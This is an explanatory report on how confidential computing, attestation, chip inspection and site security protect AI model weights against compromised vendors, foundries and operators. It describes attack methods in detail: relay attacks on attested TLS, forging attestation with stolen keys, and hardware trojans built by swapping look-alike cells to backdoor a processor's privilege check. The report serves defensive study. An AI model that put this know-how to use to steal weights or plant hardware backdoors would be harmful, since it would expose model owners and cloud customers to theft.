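A 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes a single attestation result for Intel TDX virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The result covers the processor, the virtual machine and the GPUs, so that a customer can check that they belong together before releasing secrets. This would help against an operator who combines mismatched genuine reports, but less against an attacker with a stolen processor key, who could forge the processor's half of the evidence and name any GPU in it.

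### What Intel and AMD replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the new attack "does not change" the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. Both companies had already said that their server TEEs do not fully protect against someone with physical access.

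The processor makers' position is consistent, but it conflicts with NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's threat model covers devices inserted into the main-memory connections, but its confidential computing on Hopper relies on processors whose makers exclude that attack. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's threat model would expect more protection than the complete system provides.

The encryption on existing processors has not changed. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine. They expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Intel accepted weaker memory protection when it moved to AES-XTS so that SGX could encrypt more memory. The earlier version for personal computers supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server version supports up to 1 TB.

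Since the disclosure, the chips have changed less than how people use them. Several blockchain projects have begun to check that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, or to accept only particular processors on a list. These checks rely on a statement from someone other than the chip's vendor.

### Relaying genuine evidence over a false connection

A customer can also be deceived without a stolen attestation key. Sardar distinguishes three attacks on the way evidence travels:

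- **Replay:** the attacker presents old evidence that no longer describes the machine.
- **Diversion:** the attacker has the attestation key of some machine, anywhere in the world, and redirects the customer's connection to it.
- **Relay:** the attacker passes the customer's request to a genuine machine and presents that machine's evidence as their own.

Diversion and relay both concern TLS, the protocol that protects most internet connections. In attested TLS, the server sends attestation evidence along with its usual proof of identity. For a confidential GPU, attested TLS is typically used between the customer and the virtual machine, so whoever captures that connection can receive the weights before they reach the GPU.

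*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* analysed how such protocols handle identity and found diversion attacks. In the follow-up, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) assumed that designers had already fixed diversion and looked at relay attacks. They used ProVerif, which searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol, to test seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection. Four methods each used one value (the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a value derived early in the handshake, or the server's public key), and the other three combined some of these. None of the seven prevented relay attacks.

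The cause is the order of events in the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys:

1. The client and the server exchange Diffie–Hellman values.
2. The server sends its certificate and the attestation evidence.
3. Both sides derive the keys for the actual data from the shared secret and a hash of the handshake messages.

The keys in step 3 depend on the message sent in step 2. They don't exist until after the server has sent the evidence, so the evidence can't include them. It can be tied to the beginning of the connection, but not to the keys that will encrypt the weights.

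To exploit the published vulnerability, an attacker must first extract the temporary private key that the genuine virtual machine uses for TLS. How likely that is remains disputed. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for having organisations vouch for their own machines, argues that under its assumptions such a leak requires a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues maintain that relay works without physical access, since the key could also leak through faulty software, a cloned virtual machine or a weak random number generator. They cite AMD's Zen 5 bug as an example of a weak generator, but do not claim that it exposed any particular TLS key.

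Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects to headlines that called confidential computing broken. He argues that the hardware and the signed evidence are sound, and that the flaw is in one way of combining them with TLS. This describes the study fairly, since it assumes honest hardware. But the consequence for the customer is the same as with a forged report, because the data go to a machine that the evidence does not describe.

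### Repairs to attested TLS

The most direct fix is to attest after the handshake. Both sides then derive a number from the secrets of their connection, and the virtual machine includes it in its evidence. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different numbers. If the client's connection gives 41 and the attacker's connection to the genuine machine gives 77, the genuine evidence contains 77 and the client rejects it. As of April 2026, Sardar knew of no attack on this method, but work on a formal proof was still under way.

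Van Lare, an executive at the confidential-computing company Anjuna, recommends the approach his company uses. The owner attests the protected program, then gives it a shared secret from which both sides build the connection. An impostor without the secret can't join. The owner must still deliver the secret to the attested program and nobody else, so this approach moves the binding problem to an earlier step, where it may be easier to solve.

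Two other proposals appeared in autumn 2026:

- *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a system called TLSLatch, which attests that the server's current TLS key material came from the protected machine. It holds back the client's sensitive traffic until the check succeeds. The researchers tested it on hardware from the Chinese processor company Hygon.
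- *PRA-TLS* (2026) uses a key that two protected programs can derive only if they run on the same machine. One program encrypts the customer's nonce and the other tries to decrypt it. If an attacker has relayed the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

Suppliers have responded at different speeds. The researchers told the first vendor, Cocos AI, in October 2025, and its flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 in March 2026. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis* (Oina and Miladinovic), Cocos AI describes a new design that ties the evidence to the handshake's traffic keys. In August it published two more advisories, both scored 9.1. One concerned a flaw that let its software accept evidence from AMD processors even if the field meant to tie that evidence to the connection was empty.

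The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its vulnerable implementation in July, and a proposed IETF standard was withdrawn by its writers a day later. In September, Privasys, another supplier, moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues wrote that month that the remaining implementations, from Edgeless Systems and Meta, were still vulnerable.

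Severity scores are a poor guide to the damage these attacks can do. WireTap and TEE.fail are not in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities, probably because the vendors consider physical attacks out of scope. An attack that forges any Intel report therefore has no score, while a relay attack that needs a leaked TLS key has a score of 7.5.

### If someone controls NVIDIA's signing keys

None of the attacks so far compromises NVIDIA's own keys. Someone who steals the root key, or the key of an authority below it, can certify a key pair generated on a laptop. If that person can also redirect the connection, a program on the laptop can use the public reference values to produce a report with correct measurements and receive the customer's weights.

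A stolen authority key, like a copied identity key, can't decrypt data in an uncompromised GPU that is already running. Loading different firmware wouldn't expose the session's data either. According to Gu and colleagues, after a reset NVIDIA's design deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the server can access that memory.

This limit protects weights less than it may seem to. The operator can switch off the honest machine, which no TEE prevents, and wait for the model's owner to start a new session. The owner's software then sends the same weights to the fake device.

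NVIDIA's attestation depends on several keys and services, and control of each would give an attacker something different:

| What the attacker controls | What a customer could wrongly accept | What still limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The root or a lower certificate authority | A program posing as a GPU | The attacker has to redirect a new connection |
| The key that signs reference values | Measurements of firmware NVIDIA never approved | A genuine GPU still refuses firmware without NVIDIA's signature |
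| The key that signs firmware | Nothing, if the GPU measures the firmware honestly | The measurements don't match the reference values |
| The keys for both firmware and reference values | A genuine GPU running the attacker's firmware | The attacker has to restart the GPU |
| The revocation service | A GPU whose stolen key NVIDIA has revoked | The attacker still needs that stolen key |
| The Remote Attestation Service | Any device at all | Customers who run the verifier themselves are unaffected |

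Separating these keys helps against a thief, who may get one and not another. It does little against a government that can give NVIDIA orders, because NVIDIA controls all the keys. After a theft, NVIDIA can revoke the affected authority and certify honest chips again. But if a government compels NVIDIA to issue a false certificate, NVIDIA is also the company that would have to revoke it.

A coerced vendor could also certify one fake device for use against one customer, without changing any other chip or certificate. That customer would see a valid certificate chain with an unfamiliar device identity, which is normal in a cloud where a job may run on a different GPU each day. A single false certificate might therefore never be noticed, whereas a stolen key might be discovered when the thief uses it widely.

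Governments could also put pressure on the data-centre operator. Wombatech says it is unclear whether authorities could compel cloud services to attack their own TEEs. In slides for a July 2026 IETF meeting, Sardar (2026) lists reliance on chip manufacturers outside Europe, and the supply-chain attacks this makes possible, as a problem for European sovereignty. Sardar and colleagues quote a spokesperson for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security as saying that confidential computing alone "cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty".

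Replacing the root would be slow. Verifiers use their own local copy, which protects them against a malicious driver but means every customer has to install the new root. Until a customer does, their verifier will keep accepting certificates made with the stolen key.

### An altered die with correct measurements

All of these problems concern keys, connections or the people who control them. Suppose they are solved, so that NVIDIA's authorities are honest, nobody has copied a key, the evidence is bound to the connection, and a trusted inspector has confirmed that the server is in the right building. Suppose also that the foundry has added a trojan that leaks the memory or session keys.

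The trojan in the altered accelerator imagined earlier consists of extra transistors, not code or a fuse setting, so it changes none of the 64 records. The GPU passes every check, and the foundry does not need to forge anything.

A foundry could go further and alter the measuring circuits so that the GPU runs modified firmware while reporting the hashes of NVIDIA's version. This attack would be harder, because the altered circuits would have to report the correct hashes for firmware that NVIDIA releases years after the die is made. The circuits could do this by hashing the official firmware as it arrives and then running the modified firmware instead.

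More frequent attestation would only produce a larger number of correct reports. Adding measurement records would not help either if they covered only firmware and settings, or came from circuits that the foundry could also change. Van Lare paraphrases Sardar as saying that users of confidential computing have to trust the hardware manufacturer anyway.

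## Inspecting chips and hiding the design from the foundry

An altered die can pass every attestation check, so finding the alteration requires inspecting the silicon. Inspectors compare images of the chip with the layout files that the designer sent to the foundry. Before fabrication, designers can also withhold part of the design from the foundry to make a useful trojan harder to insert.

### Destructive imaging with electron microscopes

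A die has its transistors at the bottom and many layers of metal wiring above them. Laboratories often use scanning electron microscopes to inspect a die layer by layer, which is called delayering. These microscopes can show even the latest nanometre-scale transistors, according to *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023). But they only show surfaces, so the laboratory has to destroy the chip to see inside it.

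A quicker method starts from the back of the chip. The laboratory mills and etches away the silicon beneath the transistors, then photographs only the lowest layer. The images show the standard cells and the vias, vertical metal plugs that connect each cell to the wiring and appear as bright dots. They don't show the wiring layers above, so this method would miss a trojan made only by changing wires.

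### Infrared and X-ray imaging

Even if a scan leaves the chip intact, someone could swap or alter the chip on its way back from being scanned elsewhere. Huang therefore wants users to be able to inspect their own chips on the circuit board.

His method works because silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Infrared LEDs shine through the back of the chip, and the light reflects off the lowest metal layer. An ordinary digital camera without its infrared filter can record the image in several seconds. The package must leave the back of the die exposed, as many modern packages do.

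Huang's sharpest image has pixels 1.13 micrometres wide, close to the limit for this light. A logic cell in a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the method can't identify single cells, but it can show how many memory blocks and other large circuits a chip contains.

Huang suggests combining these images with self-tests. A trojan can defeat a simple self-test by supplying the expected answer, but if the test mixes enough of the chip's internal state into a checksum, faking the answer takes extra circuitry large enough to show up in infrared. By his rough calculation, a few bits of state would be enough in a 28-nanometre process, and smaller processes would need more.

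He has since designed a chip for this kind of inspection. The FOSSi Foundation (2026) describes his Baochip-1x as a "mostly open" microcontroller, with published source code for most of its computing logic and a package suited to infrared imaging. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, a post on his blog, bunnie studios, describes one use, in which the owner counts the memory blocks in the image and compares the number with the source code. This rules out a hidden extra block where malicious software could survive a memory wipe.

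X-rays can also image a chip without damaging it. Ordinary X-ray machines show the outline of the die and the wires in the package, but almost nothing of the transistors. X-ray ptychography reveals the pattern of transistors, but it needs an extremely bright, building-sized source such as the Swiss Light Source. Few such sources exist, so nobody could check every accelerator this way.

### Forty changed cells on four chips

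*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) measured how well electron microscopy from the back of a chip finds small changes, using four chips made in processes from 90 to 28 nanometres. For each chip, a red team created ten differences between the silicon and the layout file, at random positions. Four were logic cells where the file had only filler, which occupies empty space. The other six were logic cells of a different type from those in the file. These changes stood in for trojans and did nothing harmful.

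A blue team then photographed the chips and used software to search for the differences. The software looked for vias where the file had filler, and compared every logic cell with a reference image of the same cell type.

| Process | Cells | Area | Microscope time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
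| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. It found every added cell, which is encouraging because co-author Steffen Becker, in an interview with the trade fair COMPAMED, called added cells the most likely form of trojan. Puschner sees cause for "cautious optimism", according to CASA's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*.

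An H100 accelerator's die measures about 800 mm², so one microscope would need about 3.4 years to photograph it at the speed achieved on the 28-nanometre chip. A hundred microscopes could finish in under two weeks, but Becker describes a better microscope as "a multi-million dollar investment". Smaller transistors also need higher magnification, and halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels.

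False alarms would also increase. At the 28-nanometre rate, a die with a billion cells would produce about 245,000, and checking each for ten seconds would take one person about 17 working weeks.

Inspectors could save time by checking only the crypto engine, the key storage and the random number generator, because a trojan that steals a key has to connect to one of them. But that connection may be a single wire in the upper layers, so the inspectors would have to delayer this part of the die instead of photographing it from the back.

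### Different cells that look the same

The three misses could have come from poor images, which a better microscope would fix, or from cells that have different functions but look alike. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images in 2026 to find out which.

They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For each type of cell, they aligned 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and other noise. They then compared types with the same width but different functions, since only those are useful to an attacker who swaps one cell for another. The similarity score is the fraction of the two cells' vias that line up. If two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 line up, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

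The new method found all 24 replaced cells from the original experiment, including the three that the blue team had missed. The researchers did not repeat the search for added cells. False alarms fell at 90 and 28 nanometres but rose above 5,000 at 65 nanometres, where bright specks in the images looked like vias.

| Process | False alarms for replaced cells, 2023 | False alarms for replaced cells, 2026 | Pairs with identical via patterns |
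|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 136 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 6 | more than 5,000 | 0 (closest pair scores 0.97) |
| 40 nm | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 343 | 91 | 5 |

The perfect score depended on which cells the red team happened to replace. An attacker would choose replacements from the last column. Most of the closest pairs are opposites, such as XOR and XNOR, whose outputs always differ, or a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which flips it. When the via patterns are identical, even a perfect image of them can't show which cell is present. Photographing the lowest metal layer from the front would help with some pairs, but would hardly help with these opposites, because their contacts are in the same places.

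Dorschel and colleagues used such pairs for their backdoor in the Ibex processor. Three swaps in a 65-nanometre layout, or two in a 28-nanometre one, make the circuit that checks a program's privileges allow every request, without moving any wires. Both layouts passed the standard pre-manufacture checks, and simulations confirmed that they worked.

The researchers never manufactured the altered processors. They used existing photographs of the same types of cell to judge how visible the changes would be. The backdoor is also always on, so a test program that attempts a forbidden operation would expose it. Adding a secret trigger would take many more swaps.

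Chip designers can remove the hiding places by avoiding cells that look alike. When the researchers told their design software not to use the nine types of cell in the five identical-looking 28-nanometre pairs, the layout grew by only 0.013%. A foundry could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to current accelerators. AMD's MI455X has 2-nanometre compute dies, several generations beyond the smallest process in the study, which was 28 nanometres. The average similarity between cells was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three larger processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike in newer processes, but that prediction rests on a single 28-nanometre library. Methods that make doping visible might distinguish some pairs of cells that otherwise look identical,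 but the researchers expect them to be costly across a whole die.

### How many chips to destroy

Even a perfect destructive inspection only clears the chips it destroys. If a foundry has altered a share p of a large batch, a random sample of n chips contains at least one altered chip with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1%, this first reaches 95% at n = 299. The table also gives the cost, excluding imaging, at $30,000 per chip, an H100 price cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

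| Share of chips altered | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance of including one | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | $30,000 |
| 10% | 29 | $870,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $900 million |

If the foundry altered every chip, the only difficulty is seeing the change. If it altered one chip out of 100,000 for one customer, the buyer would have to destroy 95,000 chips during inspection to have a 95% chance that the altered one was among them.

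*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes an attack between these extremes, in which a foundry employee uses a separate mask to put trojans into a few of the smart cards made for a bank. The attacker doesn't need to track the altered cards, because the same later attack can work on all of them. A foundry that wanted to spy on accelerator users in general could likewise alter some chips without controlling who receives them.

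The calculation also assumes that the buyer picks the sample at random from every wafer after delivery. A foundry that knows which chips are going to the laboratory can make sure those are clean.

If inspectors miss half of all altered chips at random, they need to open 598 chips instead of 299. But a larger sample won't help if the foundry swapped two cells that look identical, because inspectors will overlook the swap on every chip they open.

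Buyers of small, cheap chips can afford to destroy most of them. Bellemare mentions a proposal to combine destructive inspection with cut-and-choose, a method from cryptography. Suppose a buyer orders 100 security chips, destructively inspects 99 chosen at random and uses the last. If inspection is reliable, the foundry can succeed only by altering exactly one chip and hoping the buyer keeps it, which has a 1% chance of happening. Doing the same with accelerators would cost about $3 million for each one put to use.

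### Logic locking and the MiG-V processor

Designers can try to make a trojan harder to place by hiding what the circuit does. In logic locking, they add gates so that the circuit works correctly only with a secret key, which the chip's owner loads after manufacture. An added XOR gate leaves a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. An XNOR gate does the reverse. Designers also add inverters so that the foundry can't work out the correct key bit from the type of gate.

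An attacker with the layout and a working chip can find the key without trying every possible one, by feeding the chip chosen inputs and using software to rule out keys that would give different outputs. A foundry could buy a finished accelerator from the first batch, recover its key this way, and use what it learned to place a trojan in later batches of the same design.

Locking can also create new weaknesses. Reimann, Madhukumar Variyar and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Lock*, studied the MiG-V, a German processor for high-security uses and the first logic-locked RISC-V processor on the market. Its 1,024-bit locking key controls gates in eleven security-critical parts of the processor. The researchers flipped each bit of the key in turn, restarted the chip, and ran three encryption programs and one hashing program.

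Many flips stopped the board from communicating, and 87 changed the programs' output. Two of those 87 flips leaked the encryption key of ChaCha, a cipher that XORs data with a pad, as counter mode does. One exposed half of the key and the other all of it.

The full leak came from a gate in the circuit that decodes instructions. With the gate's key bit flipped, the processor still started normally but carried out one form of the OR instruction as AND, and vice versa. ChaCha uses OR to rotate numbers while it mixes the key into the pad. To rotate the hexadecimal number 12345678 by half its length, the processor forms 56780000 and 00001234. OR combines them into 56781234, but AND gives zero. The mixing therefore failed, leaving the first half of the encryption key unchanged in the pad and the second half doubled. Wherever the plaintext was all zeros, the program printed these values as its ciphertext.

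On the real board, the researchers could change the locking key only before a restart, and they had full access to the board's storage because it is an evaluation board. A finished product would restrict that access. To get around these limits, they built a copy of the processor on an FPGA and added a trojan that switches locking keys while the processor runs. The trojan increased lookup table use by less than half a percent.

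The trojan sits next to the storage for the locking key. Designers can't lock this area because the chip needs it to load the key. A foundry might not have to know the key, since a trojan could invert one chosen bit on its way to the gate.

Locking an accelerator would make it harder to design a trojan that depends on complicated control logic. It would protect the crypto engine less, because AES circuits are easy to recognise. The locking key is also one more secret to provision. If the foundry also packages and tests the chips, the owner has to load the key after delivery, so the foundry cannot fully test the chips beforehand.

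### Splitting production between two foundries

In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and a second foundry, which the designer trusts, adds the upper wiring. The first foundry needs the most advanced equipment but never receives the complete circuit. The second can use an older process because the upper wires are thicker.

How much this hides depends on where the designer splits the layers. A split low in the stack removes many connections from the first foundry's files, but the second foundry then needs nearly the same precision as the first. A higher split is easier to manufacture but leaves most of each circuit visible. Design software tends to place connected cells close together, so the first foundry can guess many of the missing wires.

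The first foundry can still recognise memory blocks and regular circuits, and it can dissect a finished chip to learn the upper wiring before the next production run. For a 2-nanometre accelerator, the designer would also need a trusted company that can finish another foundry's wafers without ruining too many. Split manufacturing therefore suits small security chips better than accelerators.

### When the designer is distrusted too

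All these methods assume an honest designer whose layout shows what the chip should contain. That assumption fails if rival states use AI chips' security features to check each other's compliance with an agreement. Baker and colleagues consider cases in which a government directs its chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies to work together to deceive the other side.

The inspecting state then has to establish that the silicon matches the disclosed layout and that the layout corresponds to a design without backdoors. It can check the silicon by delayering a random sample of chips. To compare the layout with the design, inspectors can reconstruct the circuit from the images, or rerun the design software and compare the results. Rerunning the software for a modern chip can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and it may not produce the same layout twice. Experts would then have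 to search the design for hidden functions, partly with mathematical proofs.

Sampling is more useful here than for a company that fears an attack on its own servers, because Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for months. To hide such a project, a state might have to alter a large share of its chips. If it altered 10% of them, a sample of 29 would probably include an altered chip, and if it altered all of them, any sample would.

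Inspection must also be fast, or the forbidden project could be finished first. Baker and colleagues suggest photographing many layers at once, each from a different copy of the chip. For a chip with 100 layers, inspectors would destroy 100 copies to get one complete set of images. They also suggest using many electron beams in parallel, noting that some photomask-making machines have 260,000. Nobody has yet built a chip scanner on that scale for this purpose.

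Inspectors could save more time by scanning only the chip's security module. But the module could be a decoy, so they would also have to trace its connections well beyond its edges to confirm that the rest of the chip uses it.

Disclosing the layout is a large concession by the chip's designer, because the inspecting state could copy the design or search it for weaknesses. Baker and colleagues reply that large parts of the leading designs have reportedly been stolen already. Buying chips from a foundry the inspecting state trusts would reduce the inspection needed, but a rival state would have the same reasons to distrust that foundry.

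If inspectors found a flaw, replacing the chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Replacing four million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Why an open design still needs inspection

Publishing a chip's design lets outsiders search it for flaws and lets inspectors check each part of a chip image against it. Huang points out that users inspecting a closed chip don't know what to look for. But publication also helps attackers find the keys, as the OpenTitan trojan showed.

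An open design protects against a dishonest designer, but it protects against a dishonest foundry only if someone checks the finished silicon. Bellemare calls this check "proof of fabrication" and treats it as a separate problem from publishing the design.

The chips that are easiest to inspect are much less advanced than the ones that run large models. Designers need an open manufacturing kit to publish a complete layout, and the kits Bellemare lists cover processes from 90 to 180 nanometres. Accelerators can contain an open security block such as Caliptra, but the rest of the die remains closed. An inspector could confirm that every cell of the open block is correct and still miss a closed circuit next to it that copies the key as it leaves the block.

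## Protections outside the chip and its vendor

Destructive inspection can't verify the particular chip that will run a model, so an owner may have to use one that could be compromised. The owner can still limit the damage by controlling where the machine is kept, which other devices handle the data and how much of it can leave the building.

### Owner endorsement with TEE Anchor

The interposer attacks of 2025 require physical access, but an attestation report doesn't show where a machine is. *TEE Anchor* adds a signature from the organisation that runs the machine. It relies on the Chip ID, which is unique to each processor and appears in the attestation report or in the vendor's certificates.

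1. The organisation checks a new machine's report or certificate against the processor vendor's root and reads the Chip ID.
2. It puts the Chip ID in a certificate, signs the certificate under its own root and publishes it to customers.
3. A customer verifies the machine's attestation report in the usual way.
4. The customer then checks the organisation's certificate and compares its Chip ID with the one in the verified evidence. If the two differ, the customer rejects the machine.

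Suppose the organisation has certified processors 41, 42 and 43, and an attacker elsewhere extracts the signing key of processor 17. The attacker can forge any report with this key, but the vendor's certificate ties the key to processor 17, which the organisation hasn't certified, so the customer rejects the report. If one of the organisation's own machines is compromised, the organisation can revoke the certificate it issued for that machine without waiting for the vendor.

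The scheme takes little computing time. The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds for Intel's TDX, adding 36% to the time for ordinary verification, and enrolling a machine took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds. It takes more effort to run a certificate authority, keep the list of machines up to date and guard the machines. The customer also has to trust the organisation to do all this, so the scheme doesn't help a customer who distrusts the operator.

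TEE Anchor can't detect an altered die, because the die is in the organisation's own machine and has a genuine Chip ID, which the organisation signs without knowing about the alteration. The scheme's threat model excludes hardware compromised in the supply chain.

Two attacks on keys also get past it:

- **A key copied at the factory.** If someone copied the key of processor 41 before delivery, the copy has the right Chip ID. *TEE Anchor* suggests that organisations reset such secrets when they install a machine, where the processor allows it.
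- **A stolen vendor root key.** The thief can certify a new key and put a Chip ID from the organisation's published list in the certificate.

The organisation could stop a thief who has the vendor's root key by certifying each processor's public key instead of its Chip ID, as the Open Compute Project draft does for devices. TEE Anchor does not do this because processors' attestation keys change with every security update, so the organisation would have to issue new certificates each time.

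The prototype covers Intel and AMD CPUs and, in emulation, Arm's design. It does not cover GPUs, so the software in an endorsed virtual machine still has to establish which GPU it is using.

Processor vendors offer similar schemes for their own products. AMD can give a registered cloud provider's machines a signing key tied to that provider. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign an identifier of its Intel machines. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a factory reset changes this identifier, which invalidates old endorsements. When that essay appeared, Google Cloud had no such signature for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone could start Google's published firmware on a server at home and get an attestation that looked like one from Google's data centre.

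### When two vendors are better than one

Adding a second vendor can make an attack harder or easier. Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the other. If the attacker must compromise both, the chance of success is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If either one is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%.

An attacker must defeat both layers of encryption to read data that has been encrypted twice. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force on how AI developers could protect models from the most capable states. It requires double encryption for links between facilities, using at least two devices from different suppliers. The inner device encrypts the data, and the outer one encrypts the result with a different key. A compromised outer device can leak only ciphertext, and if the inner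 device stops encrypting, the outer one still protects the traffic. The inner device does handle plaintext, so it must have no other way to send data out, such as a radio signal.

In a confidential virtual machine with a GPU, the main processor and the GPU both handle the weights in plaintext. Intel offers a service that attests an Intel-based virtual machine and an NVIDIA GPU in one procedure (Intel, 2026). This helps catch wrong firmware in either part, but a trojan in either chip can still leak the weights.

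| Arrangement | Attacker's aim | What the attacker must compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Two encryption devices in series | Read traffic recorded outside | Both |
| A main processor and a GPU that both handle the weights | Copy the weights | Either |
| Two accelerators that repeat a calculation and compare results | Get a wrong answer accepted | Both |
| The same two accelerators | Copy the weights | Either |
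| Two servers that hold random shares of the data | Read the data | Both |

Repeating a calculation on a second vendor's accelerator protects the integrity of the results, but it roughly doubles the hardware cost and adds another place where the weights could leak. Splitting the data into secret shares protects its confidentiality, but computing on shares is still far too slow for the largest models.

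These gains depend on the vendors being independent. If both use the same foundry, and it has a 3% chance of being hostile, the chance that both are compromised is at least about 3%, however careful the vendors are. Thiergart and colleagues define suppliers as different if different companies produce the encryption devices, but those devices could still contain chips from the same foundry.

### NVIDIA's external security chips

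On some NVIDIA boards, a separate Microchip controller authenticates the Foundation Security Processor's firmware. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU's permanent start-up code authenticates the same firmware, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one check still has to pass the other.

NVIDIA certifies the external chips too, so the attestation does not have two independent roots, even though the two checks have different makers. A switch tray in NVIDIA's GB200 rack has five of these chips, which measure the firmware of the management controller, an FPGA, the main processor and two NVLink switches. NVIDIA also supplies the reference values for these measurements. Someone who controlled NVIDIA's root and reference values could therefore forge evidence about both the protected component and the chip that checks it.

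The external chip also can't find a trojan in the GPU, because it checks the contents of flash memory, not the GPU's circuits.

A server can also check its components. In an Open Compute Project design, the server or an outside service collects each device's measurements and certificates, then decides whether to accept the device. The server's owner makes the final decision, but the evidence still depends on the device makers' attestation roots.

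Baker and colleagues propose separate monitoring devices for states that distrust each other's chips. Some would record the data that accelerators exchange, and others would measure properties such as power consumption. Accelerator designers must balance security against speed and release date, whereas a separate device can be simple, open to inspection by both sides and made by a different supply chain. Such devices could reveal that a cluster is running an undeclared workload, but they are less likely to detect a trojan that leaks a few hundred bits. States would first have to develop, build and vet them, and any monitor that sees plaintext could itself leak it.

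### Guarded sites and sealed enclosures

Guards can stop an accomplice from recording signals on the wires inside a data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. Thiergart and colleagues go further, asking that the most sensitive areas have no windows, wireless devices or gaps in the walls, and that nobody work there alone. They also ask that visitors, including the hardware vendor's staff, be escorted at all times.

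The alarm rules require guards to respond within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its sensitive material. According to the essay, the TEE.fail attack took about 15 minutes. A five-minute response could interrupt an outsider, but an employee who is supposed to be there may never set off the alarm.

Shielding is a defense against an altered die that leaks a key by radio. Thiergart and colleagues require racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. They also require dedicated power conditioning, so that nobody outside can read secrets from changes in the site's electricity use. These measures work even if nobody has identified the trojan in the die, but they don't block a signal hidden in permitted network traffic.

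A tamper-responding enclosure protects an unattended machine. Its sensors detect attempts to open it, and the machine then erases its keys. Thiergart and colleagues want protection for every part of an accelerator that holds plaintext, including its memory, but leave the choice of mechanism to the organisation. Baker and colleagues list the design of suitable server enclosures as an open problem. Until those are available, they suggest using enclosures that show signs of tampering and having inspectors check a random sample. An enclosure can't undo earlier tampering, and it would also protect a trojan already inside.

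Two parties can also split custody. In the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues describe, one state supplies and operates the computers while the other controls the building around them. The second state blocks radio signals, limits the cables and checks that departing staff carry no storage devices. The first state doesn't have to trust the second's chips, and the second doesn't have to trust the first with its secrets. This requires a separate site that both states guard.

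Remote customers need evidence that the guards exist. *TEE Anchor* compares two proposals for providing it:

- **Data Center Execution Assurance** links the processor's report to a Trusted Platform Module that the cloud provider has certified. Getting a signed statement from a hardware module takes about 550 milliseconds, and the module adds another component that could have flaws.
- **Proof of Cloud** is a shared register that links Chip IDs to physical locations. Several organisations run it and add a machine by majority vote. So far, people have to visit and identify each machine, which is slow, and a visit can't show that the machine stayed untouched afterwards.

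Neither proposal provides evidence about the transistors, and both require trust in whoever confirms the location. A government could still compel the operator to cooperate. The essay gives the example of national security letters, which are US demands for records that come with a gag order. The government issued over 11,000 of them in 2023. These letters cover records such as subscriber details, so forcing an operator to tamper with a server would require another legal power. If that power also came with a gag order, the customer would not find out.

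### Limits on outgoing traffic

A limit on outgoing traffic works even if every chip in the building is compromised, as long as the device enforcing it is secure. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 GB over the network. Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware limit on traffic leaving the computers that hold the weights, but have not yet specified its size. They assume that a model is much larger than the answers it needs to send out.

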